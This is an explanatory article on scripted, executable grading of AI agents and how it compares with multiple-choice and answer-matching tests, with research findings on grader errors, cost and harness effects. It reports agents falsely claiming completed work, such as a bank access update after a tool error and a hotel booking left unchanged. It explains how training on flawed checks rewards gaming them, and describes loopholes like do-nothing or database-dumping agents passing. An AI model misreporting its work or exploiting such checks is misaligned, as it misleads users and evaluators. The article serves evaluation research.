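# Executable test-based grading of agents that act in software workspaces

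## How a scripted check grades an agent's work

An executable grader is a set of scripts that inspects the result of an AI agent's run and returns a verdict or a score. The agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands, query a database or operate a desktop, usually over many steps. Its work leaves changes, such as an edited file or a new database row, that a program can check without relying on the agent's own account. Programmers have long checked code by running tests on it. Over the past few years, researchers have extended this method to websites, desktops and business systems, where the tests may check a booking or a spreadsheet.

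### A hotel booking, from instruction to verdict

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a system that runs agents through simulated customer-service and office work. In one small invented task from the article, a hotel guest with an upcoming stay asks a support agent for a quiet room. The task's *instruction*, the text that tells the agent what to do, consists of the guest's message and the hotel company's policies.

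The *workspace* is the software environment that the agent can read and change during the task. In this example, it is a set of made-up records, with tools for looking them up and editing them. The records include the booking, whose `special_requests` field holds an empty list, and an open support ticket. In other tasks, the workspace might be a code repository, a container (an isolated environment for running software) or a whole desktop.

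A model only produces text, so it needs a program, called the *harness*, to connect it to its tools and run it through the task. Here, the harness sends the model's requests to the booking system and returns the results. ThinkingBox's harness also has a second language model play the guest, who gives the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes an "agent harness", which turns the model into an agent, from an "evaluation harness", which hands out tasks, records the steps and runs the graders. ThinkingBox does both jobs. A score depends on both the model and its harness.

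In the failing run that Microsoft describes, the agent asks for the reference, looks up the reservation and tells the guest that the request is on the booking. The *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and observations, reads like good service. But in the *final state*, the contents of the workspace when the agent stops, the `special_requests` list is still empty.

A *check* is one scripted condition within the grader. For this booking it is a line of Python:

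`assert "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines" in booking["special_requests"]`

Two more lines of the script require the ticket to have the status "solved" and the right resolution code. The condition on the booking is false, so the *verdict*, the grader's overall result, is a fail.

In the ThinkingBox paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) write the same arrangement as a formula. A task is x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where b₀ is the initial records, g the user's goal, T the tools, U the rules for the simulated user, and C the checks. Each check cᵢ returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ. A single zero makes the product zero, so an agent that updates the booking but forgets the ticket fails. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation describes an adapter that connects the system to other software. The adapter keeps the same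 pass-or-fail verdict and reports infrastructure failures separately, so a crashed server never counts against the agent.

Most graders also use hidden tests and a reference solution. *Hidden tests* are checks that the agent cannot see while it works; ThinkingBox hides both the checks and the expected records. A *reference solution* is a known correct result, often the original human-written fix, which test writers use to build or try out the grader. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models, for command-line agents. It generates a reference sequence of commands with every task, but an agent need not reproduce that sequence, because the checks cover only the end state and the side effects.

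Li and colleagues examined 79,853 runs by 12 models that had failed their executable checks, to see how many would have looked finished to a cruder grader that relied on the transcript. In 84.86% of the runs, the agent had closed the conversation cleanly. In 80.88%, it had also made at least one call to a tool that changes records, and in 67.24%, the last tool response contained no explicit error as well. These shares assume the executable checks were right, so they include any correct work that the checks wrongly rejected. In one clear case of failure, an employee of a fictional bank asks for more access to an internal application, the provisioning tool returns an error, and the agent then tells him it has updated his access. The grader finds 12 access records where there should be 13.

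### Two ways for the verdict to be wrong

Graders are programs that somebody wrote, and they make errors in both directions. A *false positive* is a pass for work that does not do what the task asked. A *false negative* is a fail for work that does. On the hotel booking they look like this:

| | The agent did what the guest asked | The agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader returns a pass** | Correct pass | False positive: the script only searches the closing message for the word "added" |
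| **Grader returns a fail** | False negative: the script demands one fixed order of tool calls, and the agent opened the ticket first | Correct fail |

Microsoft's example of a brittle test is one that requires tool calls in a fixed order. An agent might skip a redundant profile lookup, or repeat a read after a temporary error, and still leave the records correct.

The line of Python above could also grade a run wrongly. Li and colleagues print a run of a quiet-room task on the same booking in which the model, GPT-5.4, wrote only "quiet room" into the field. Their grader passed it. Microsoft's line would have failed it because the words about elevators and ice machines are missing. That fail would have been a false negative, since the guest in this run never mentioned elevators. If the guest had mentioned them, the pass from Li and colleagues' grader would have been a false positive. Even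 with the same script and the same record, whether a grade is correct depends on what the task asked.

Sometimes people disagree about that standard. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Readers who think the task was to help the customer will call that a false negative, but those who think it was to apply the policy as intended may not.

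### Reasoning and grounding

A fail on the booking task also doesn't show what went wrong during the run. The agent may have failed at *reasoning* or at *grounding*. Reasoning means drawing the right conclusion or plan from information already supplied. Grounding means tying conclusions and actions to the actual workspace by finding the relevant facts, acting on the right object and noticing the effect.

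In the printed run, company policy made quiet-room requests free but not guaranteed, and a ticket about the same request was already open. The agent needed reasoning to work out from those facts that it should add the preference, promise nothing and reuse the ticket. It needed grounding to find the policy and the ticket, and to edit only this guest's booking. The agent in Microsoft's failing run may well have had the right plan, but it never compared the plan with the record.

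The line between grounding and reasoning is a working distinction, and some failures fit both categories. When the bank's provisioning tool returned an error, the message was part of the agent's input. The false claim that followed could count as a grounding failure, because the agent didn't notice the effect of an action, or as a reasoning failure, because it didn't draw an obvious conclusion from the text it was given.

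Authors also differ on what counts as grounding. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that language-processing researchers use "grounding" for any link between text and data or something other than text, while cognitive scientists use it for the way two speakers establish the shared information they need. Researchers on desktop agents often use it much more narrowly, for the ability to find the right spot on the screen to click. *ACCORD* (2026) comes close to the definition above. It describes a "grounding gap", one form of which is an agent acting before it has read the facts it needs. That form accounted for 8 of 30 failures in a text-based household simulation and 11 of 30 in a simulated set of everyday apps. Both samples are small and come from a single model.

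*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines grounding more broadly. Its "action grounding" includes inferring from the state of an environment whether an action is feasible and what it still lacks, much of which is reasoning by the definition above. Agents in its tests succeeded on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action, and on 29–53% when feasibility depended on something the instruction left out. *Sentry* (2026) does not separate grounding from reasoning, and files claims, plans and actions that lack support in the agent's observations under "reasoning & grounding failures". Comparing percentages of "grounding failures" across papers therefore requires comparing their definitions first.

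### From matching answers to inspecting desktops

Most tests of language models have not needed a workspace. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a short list of options and a script compares its pick with the correct one. *LangProBe* (2025) describes this procedure for MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions with four options each. The script checks whether the letter the model chose matches the letter of the correct option.

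In answer matching, the model writes its own answer and the grader compares it with a stored one. The grader may require identical text, check only that the stored answer appears somewhere in the reply, or have a second language model judge whether the two mean the same thing. A question in either format is a *static item* if the model answers it from supplied material without acting.

Matching against a reference works badly for code, because endlessly many different programs do the same thing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested BLEU, a score for textual overlap with a reference, and found that programs that gave wrong results often scored higher than programs that worked. The paper introduced HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The model writes a single function for each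 problem, and the grader runs the unit tests, small programs that call the function with known inputs and check the outputs. Chen and colleagues credit the idea of grading by unit tests to work from 2019 and 2020 on translating code and pseudocode. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) moved from single functions to whole repositories, with 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. The codebases averaged about 3,000 files, not counting tests. The grader applied the model's edit and ran the project's own tests. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. In those first experiments, a search program chose which files to show the models, and at one common setting it found none of the files that the human fix had changed in almost half of the cases. Agents that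 search the repository themselves came later, and Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had screened, rose from 40% to above 80% within one year.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of grading to websites in July 2023, a few months before SWE-bench. It provides working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, with 812 tasks to complete on them. For questions such as when a customer last bought shampoo, the grader compares the agent's answer with the expected one. For tasks that change something, it reads the site's database or pages to check, for instance, whether an order exists. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while humans completed 78.24%.

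*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a full Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, with 369 tasks, some involving several applications. Each task has its own starting state and evaluation script, and the full set required 134 different evaluation functions. One script reads the browser's stored cookies to check whether Amazon's are gone. Humans completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 leading agents had scored above 85% on the Verified version of the benchmark, higher than the human figure.

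The tasks have grown longer in response. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) asks agents to carry information across applications, files and messages over hundreds of steps. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and *Desktop-Delta Bench* reports a full completion rate of 20.6% for the best configuration.

### What rests on a verdict

People use these scores to choose between models. On ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of its runs and GPT-5.4 passed 65.36%, a difference equal to about six tasks. That difference is already within the statistical noise that Li and colleagues report, and a few faulty checks that happened to favor one model's usual approach could create or erase a gap of that size.

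Developers also use scripted checks to make safety decisions. To find out whether a model can break into a server, a developer may put it in a workspace with a server to attack and have a script check whether it got in. A false negative would make the model appear to lack a dangerous ability that it has. Accuracy also matters for more ordinary work. In ThinkingBox's bank tasks, an agent fails if it gives an employee more access than policy allows, and a company about to give an agent that job needs the check to be right.

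A check's verdicts can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards some of a model's attempts, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Li and colleagues used ThinkingBox's verdicts as the reward for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, and its pass rate on the benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. Training also reinforces behavior that passes a flawed check. If a pass required only a closing message containing the word "added", the model would learn to write that message, whatever happened to the booking.

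## Choosing between multiple choice, answer matching and a workspace test

An executable grader takes a lot of work to get right, and many claims about a model don't need one. In the example of the hotel guest who wants a quiet room, an evaluator could show a model the hotel's policy and four possible replies, and ask which reply complies. Or the evaluator could ask what the agent may promise the guest, and compare the answer with a stored one. Neither test would have caught the agent in Microsoft's failing run, which said the right thing but left the booking unchanged. But both take little work, and one of them may be enough if the claim is only that the model understands the policy.

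### Multiple choice and the correction for guessing

A multiple-choice score is the share of questions that the model gets right. Evaluators have to decide how to handle replies that contain no letter the grading script can recognize. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the language knowledge behind early reading lessons, sends these replies to a language model that looks for the intended letter. It leaves any reply that remains unclear out of the score instead of counting it as wrong.

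A model that picks at random still gets one question in k right on average, where k is the number of options. The usual correction is:

adjusted score = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here a is the observed accuracy. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, the numerator is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, the denominator is 0.75, and the adjusted score is 60%. The formula assumes a simplified test-taker who knows the answer to a fraction p of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Their accuracy is a = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the formula. A model with 25% accuracy gets an adjusted score of zero, and one below 25% gets a negative score.

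Real models don't guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses at even odds, so the correction credits it with knowledge it doesn't have. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same 981 questions twice, once with five options and once with borrowed options added to make ten. The adjusted scores were 92.1% and 81.2%. They should have been about the same if the model had either known an answer or picked blindly. The second score may also be lower because some borrowed options happen to be correct. *Turkish MMLU Pro* therefore treats the adjusted score as a reference value, not as an estimate of knowledge.

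The chance score isn't always 1/k either. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges, with the questions themselves hidden. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2% because it answered A 92% of the time and A was the right answer on 29% of the items, so its margin over 25% isn't evidence of legal knowledge. Ovcharov's correction calculates the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone and subtracts that instead of a flat 25%.

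Multiple choice gives an evaluator a precise number cheaply. In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, four downloadable models each answered 12,000 questions on one Mac mini over two days, generating little more than one token, or word fragment, per question. Static questions also isolate knowledge better than a workspace test can, because the model has no tool to misuse and no server to wait for. A wrong answer is therefore much more likely to mean that the model didn't know.

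### Answering with the question hidden

The guessing correction doesn't account for options that give the answer away. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (*Artifacts or Abduction*, 2024) gave four models the options from three sets of questions, without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, the model beat the score for always choosing the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memorized questions alone could explain these scores.

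Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without ever seeing a question. They then tested it on items it hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 41% | 10% |
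| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder successor to MMLU. A language model wrote its additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to spot. Their results show how much information the options contain, but not that an ordinary model uses it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

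Models that can answer from the options alone may not rely on them when they can also see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions to expose models that rely on the options, and found no such reliance in the 12 models they tested. Models can also use knowledge and reasoning when the question is hidden. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning that models wrote out when they saw only the options. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of grade-school science questions right this way. Models sometimes picked the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts or guessed the question and answered that. When models guessed the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time on science items they answered correctly,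 against 9% on those they got wrong. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also supports being less worried about shortcuts. After accounting for how models had reached their answers, it found similar or mixed accuracy on items with and without shortcuts.

Still, an evaluator can't assume that the problem is small for a new model. Ovcharov tried to fix it by deleting the items that could be answered from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, each item's options eight times in shuffled order and removed every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, with the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Three other strong models also kept a clear advantage, while 14 more did little better than their preferences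 for certain answer letters would predict. Picking out the one option that reads like real Ukrainian law takes some legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model can answer the question.

So an evaluator has to run the options-only test on each model they evaluate. Writing the options differently may work better than filtering them. Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a set of law-exam questions with options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. Scores fell to chance when the question was hidden.

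Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from ruling out bad options when they can see the question. They pooled the 20 options from five questions about the same passage and asked the model to match each question to its answer. A model that recognizes the right answers should score as well on the pooled list as on ordinary multiple choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Multiple choice therefore inflates some models' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Gemma 3 12B on ordinary multiple choice but lower on the pooled list.

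The experimenters also deleted the correct answer from some questions and told the models that they could reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models gave an answer anyway at least 87% of the time. Ordinary multiple choice doesn't test whether a model can reject every option, because the correct answer is always listed.

### Matching a free answer to a reference

Taking the options away removes the shortcut. Chandak and colleagues compared questions with and without options on hard competition math, where a rule-based program could reliably grade the free answers of their test model, Qwen2.5-7B. They then used Scott's π to measure how well other ways of grading agreed with those results. Scott's π has the same form as the guessing correction. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement.

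Multiple choice reached an agreement (π) of only 0.26. Agreement rose to 0.43 when the model had to judge each option separately as true or false. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than working out whether it is right. DeepSeek V3, a very large model, reached 0.72 as a judge without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the correct answer.

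The low figure for multiple choice comes from a comparison that judged it by whether the model could produce the answer unaided. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer. Those cases wouldn't be errors if the goal were to test whether a model can recognize a correct answer.

Chandak and colleagues also had people grade free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models that compared answers with a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without the options, scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20% and some models changed rank. Free-form answers cost no more to collect and grade, because models write more when they have options to compare. But the conversion eliminated more than half of the questions, which were too vague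 without their options or had several right answers, and the remaining questions leaned towards science and math.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue for a similar conclusion in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* They say that picking an answer and producing one are separate skills, and that people mostly need the second. They count multiple choice as 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, but found that users asked the model to evaluate or compare something in only about 7% of a sample of ChatGPT queries. They would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension and for checking objective facts, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers so that a model scores better by abstaining than by answering wrongly.

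The reliability of an answer-matching score depends on the matcher. *Exact matching*, which requires identical text, can reject a correct answer because of differences in spacing. *TinyV* (2025) lists examples from math, such as a reference of "f(x) = 2 x" and an answer of "f(x)=2x".

*Normalized matching* cleans up both strings before comparing them, for instance by removing spaces or converting fractions to decimals, but it still rejects many correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that provably kept their meaning and ran them through four widely used math checkers. The best accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that checkers of this kind rarely accept a wrong answer. But in one study it cites, they recognized only 86–93% of correct answers in math and 35–58%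 in general science. Answers that are lists or phrases are the hardest to match. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Gemini may have wrongly accepted some of these answers, but it is unlikely to have been wrong about most of them.

A looser rule is to search the reply for the reference answer. This accepts a correct answer inside a long sentence, but it also accepts "not Paris" when the reference is "Paris", or a reply that lists every city in France. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this rule, together with an unvalidated model judge, inflated scores on the WebArena website tasks by 1.4–5.2%.

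*Model-judged matching*, which uses a second language model as the judge, can be very reliable when the answers are simple. On questions from South Korea's college entrance exam with whole-number answers, *KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports that its judge and a set of fixed rules agreed on 99.31% of runs. Answers in words are harder to judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal statutes, the judge passed only about 3% of wrong answers but rejected 15% of the answers that human graders had accepted, including some that were true but less specific than the reference. Gupta and Joshi cite another judge that was too lenient, passing 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of math questions. An evaluator using a judge needs to check it against human grades on the same subject, because its accuracy on other subjects is weak evidence of its accuracy on that one.

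No judge can make up for a gap in the reference answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found during development that its answer lists lacked some valid synonyms, but only because many models kept giving them. The benchmark takes a majority vote of three judges from different companies. But as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out, combining judges can't remove an error they share. Judges that all work from the same incomplete list will share the errors it causes.

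Some tasks have too many right answers to list. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking a model for a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a loop. Countless graphs qualify, and comparing the model's graph with a stored one is itself hard, but a short program can check for a loop. Scripted checks on a bug fix or an edited spreadsheet work the same way.

### What a workspace test costs

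Someone has to build the tasks for a workspace test, and each one needs a believable project, a solution that works every time, hidden tests and a grader. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a set of 77 command-line tasks with a three-hour limit. For 30 of the tasks, they started from a working scientific or engineering program, showed the agent examples of the program's behavior, and asked the agent to rebuild it. The grader then ran the rebuilt program on cases the agent hadn't seen.

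Running the tasks costs more still. Across 15 models, the average task took 94 minutes of model time and cost about $48 at list prices. One pass through the whole set cost $285 with the cheapest model and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, and at least 83% of each model's total went to tasks it never solved. Most workspace tests cost less. One pass of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). Even so, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many agents through the same benchmarks, did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on one set of web tasks because of an expected bill of about $20,000.

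High costs lead to small tests, and small tests give wide error bars. For a model that passes half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points on 77 tasks and less than one point on 12,000 quiz questions. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32, a gap too small to show which is better at this kind of work. Repeating each task averages out luck within that task, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from having few tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes one test that uses repetition, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives each agent five attempts at each of its 89 tasks.

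The harness also affects the result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of repository tasks, in one harness and 55.4% in another. The paper argues that such gaps are often larger than the improvements developers announce for new models.

Harness comparisons usually rely on a single run of each combination of model and harness, but agents don't get the same tasks right every time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard repository tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Some real effects remained, but they depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them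 by 14 points with another model. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points about 80% of the time.

Multiple-choice and answer-matching scores depend on the wording of the prompt, but they depend much less on third-party software than workspace test scores do. A workspace test is worth the extra money and uncertainty when the claim is about getting work done, because no cheaper test shows whether an agent can find the right record, change it and leave everything else unchanged. None of the three formats protects against a model having already seen the solutions in training.

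### An agent that does nothing can pass

In a multiple-choice test, the expected score for blind guessing can be calculated from the number of options. In a workspace test, an agent that does nothing should score zero. Zhu and colleagues checked this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline and retail customers. Some customers ask for things that policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, and the grader accepted any run that left it unchanged, including runs in which the agent did nothing.

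An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Its airline score was higher than the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option quiz and the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent could also pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by printing the entire database, because the grader for those tasks only checked whether the reply contained a piece of database text.

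An evaluator can't calculate such a floor from the task format but can easily measure it. This takes one run of a do-nothing agent through the whole test, and the evaluator publishes its score next to the others. Subtracting the 38 points, as the guessing correction would, is unfair to good agents. An agent that reads the fare rules and turns the customer down has earned its pass, even though it leaves the same final state as an agent that never started. To tell the two apart, the grader also has to look at the trajectory. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) calls the behavior worth rewarding "investigated non-action", meaning that the agent looked into the case and then chose not to act. Scoring the forbidden requests separately would also have made the problem on τ-bench obvious.

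### Matching the format to the claim

The table below matches each claim an evaluator might want to make with the least resource-intensive format that can support it. Evaluators can also combine formats, and the next section covers experiments that present the same cases to models as both static items and workspace tasks.

| Claim to test | Cheapest format that can test it | What that format leaves untested |
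|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes a fact or rule, such as a hotel's policy on quiet rooms | Multiple choice, plus a run of the same model with the questions hidden | Whether it can state the rule unaided or follow it at work |
| The model can tell a good answer from bad ones, as a reviewer must | Multiple choice | Whether it can write a good answer |
| The model notices when no answer on offer is right | Multiple choice with some correct answers deleted | Whether an agent would stop and look into a problem before acting |
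| The model can produce a short answer, and only one answer is correct | Normalized matching for numbers and formulas, model-judged matching for words | Questions with several good answers |
| The model draws the right conclusion from a log or policy | Answer matching, with the document in the prompt | Whether it would have found the document |
| The model can write a function to a clear specification | Unit tests on the code it returns, without an agent | Finding the right file and fitting into existing code |
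| An agent can fix a bug, update a record or finish a desktop task | Workspace test | Results in other harnesses, and anything the checks don't inspect |
| An agent leaves records alone when policy forbids a change | Workspace test that also checks what the agent looked up, plus a do-nothing run | Whether it held back for the right reason |

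## What each format shows about reasoning and grounding

An evaluator can give a model the same case twice, once as a static item and once as a task in a workspace, and compare the results. *From Evidence to Action* did this with 100 cases from its benchmark, SafeActBench. When a model was given all the records and only had to judge a proposed action, it was right 95–99% of the time, depending on the model and harness. When it had to look up the records and take the action itself, it succeeded on 28–52% of the same cases.

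The two versions differed in more than whether the model had to find the facts, so comparing them doesn't establish that these models reason well and are bad at grounding. Other studies that separate the steps more carefully have found reasoning failures too.

### The same case as a judgment and as a task

SafeActBench contains 656 simulated cases from areas such as customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. Each of the 100 matched cases calls for exactly one action. In the static version of a request to refund a duplicate charge, the model would get the relevant records and a proposed tool call, such as a refund of charge C2, and decide whether to allow, block or defer the call. In the interactive version, the agent gets only the request and a set of tools. It has to find the charge, confirm that the charge is a duplicate and can be refunded, then write and submit the tool call.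 Cases like these require six or seven specific lookups on average.

The grader for the interactive version reads the trajectory as well as the final state. It keeps an *evidence ledger*, a list of the facts that the agent has established so far. Each fact is tied to the tool response it came from and to the record it describes. If the agent reads that charge C1 was for $49.99, the ledger doesn't credit it with knowing the amount of C2, even if the two amounts are the same. The rule for an action *a* with a set of required facts R(*a*) is:

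supported(*a*) ⟺ every fact in R(*a*) is established before *a*

The agent can gather the facts in any order, but nobody tells it which ones the ledger requires. It can therefore refund the right charge for the right amount and still fail because it never confirmed that the charge was a duplicate. A grader that checked only the final state would pass that run.

This makes the score depend on somebody's judgment about which facts are necessary. Two annotators independently reviewed 813 requirements from 120 cases and agreed 93% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary. Reviewers also checked the ledger's verdicts on 300 actions by agents and disagreed with five. The low interactive scores are therefore unlikely to be mostly due to grading errors, though they reflect a stricter standard than most workspace tests use.

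### Where the runs went wrong

The ledger also shows when each run went wrong. *From Evidence to Action* tested five models, each in two harnesses, on all 131 single-action cases. In runs where the agent acted, it did so before the evidence was complete 37–67% of the time. When it waited for complete evidence, it succeeded 93–100% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations and 83% in the tenth.

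Agents sometimes made mistakes at the last step. For example, GPT-5.6 had to submit a filtered bibliography. It made all the required lookups and read a record that gave the bibliography's identifier as `cites_filtered_v3`, but then submitted `cset_filtered_61`. This is a grounding failure, because the agent had the right plan but acted on the wrong object.

When the right outcome was to change nothing, agents also quit before finishing the required lookups in 22–63% of runs. The final state was correct in all of these runs, as it was in the 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks that the do-nothing agent passed.

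The 95% success rate after complete evidence may overstate how well agents would do if they were made to look everything up, because the cases in which an agent finishes its lookups may be the easier ones. *From Evidence to Action* also tested software that organized an agent's evidence and checked the form of its proposed action before submission. On the single-action cases, this changed success rates by between −1.3 and +3.4 percentage points. On cases with a chain of actions, the software also ran lookups automatically. The success rate of GLM-5.2 in ZCode, a harness made for the GLM models, then rose from 12.1% to 58.0%, while that of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code stayed at about 60%. GLM's main problem on those cases seems to have been finding the records, while something else limited Claude.

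Acting too early can also be a reasoning failure. In a separate experiment on 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, leaving the agent without grounds to act. Three agents still acted about half the time. In 65 of those 66 runs, they had queried the tool that should have returned the record, although they may not have asked for that exact record. When the researchers then gave the agents the relevant tool responses, with the record still missing, the agents acted in 13 to 18 of the 43 cases. They no longer had to search for anything, so their error was failing to conclude that they should stop.

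### What the gap leaves mixed together

In the static version of the 100 cases, every proposed action was permitted, so a model that always answered "allow" would have scored 100%. The scores of 95–99% show that the models recognized valid actions, but give little evidence of whether they would have caught invalid ones. In a separate test of 24 proposed actions that contained a wrong detail, the three combinations of model and harness rejected all 24. That rules out blind approval, but a model that missed one invalid action in ten would still have an 8% chance of rejecting all 24.

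In a second experiment, the researchers corrected the baseline by turning 33 cases into 99 scenarios, with each answer correct in one-third of them, so that always answering "allow" would score 33.3%. They also supplied the proposed action in both versions and graded only the answer. The agent in the interactive version still had to find the evidence, but it didn't have to write the tool call or satisfy the ledger.

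| Model and harness | 100 cases, static | 100 cases, interactive | Balanced scenarios, static | Balanced scenarios, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect | 95.0% | 52.0% | 90.1% | 79.0% |
| GLM-5.2 in Inspect | 97.0% | 28.0% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| GLM-5.2 in ZCode | 99.0% | 33.0% | 94.9% | 81.8% |

In seven of the eight combinations with enough data, scores were 5 to 22 points higher on the static version than on the interactive version. In the other, they were 10 points lower. Formatting explains much of the two extremes. GLM-5.2 in Inspect, a harness that all the models shared, had the 10-point deficit and gave 23 unusable answers in the static version and one in the interactive version. Claude Opus 5 in Inspect had the 22-point lead and gave 5 unusable answers in the static version and 24 in the interactive version.

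For the other six combinations, having to find the evidence lowered scores by 5 to 13 points. Most of the original gap of 43 to 69 points therefore seems to come from the other differences: writing the action, judging when there is enough evidence, and meeting a stricter standard. The experiments can't separate their effects. Quoting only the first comparison would greatly overstate how much agents lose by having to look things up.

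### Asking about the facts and the action separately

Another way to locate a failure is to stop an agent mid-task and question it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, did this with 19,663 snapshots from household simulations, text games, customer service and other tasks. Each snapshot contains the goal, the history and all the available next actions. The researchers asked separately for the best next action and for facts such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying.

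Most of the 18 systems tested were fast decision models, which score a list of options in one pass and write no text. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, served as a reference. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred for three systems.

| System | All facts right, action right | All facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
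| JEV (a fast decision model) | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (no reasoning step) | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |

For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in snapshots where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This share is high partly because these systems usually read correctly, and it doesn't show that reading has little effect on acting. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94% of snapshots, so about 94% of its errors would have occurred in those snapshots if reading and acting were unrelated. But it chose wrongly about 10% of the time when its facts were right and about 30% when at least one was wrong.

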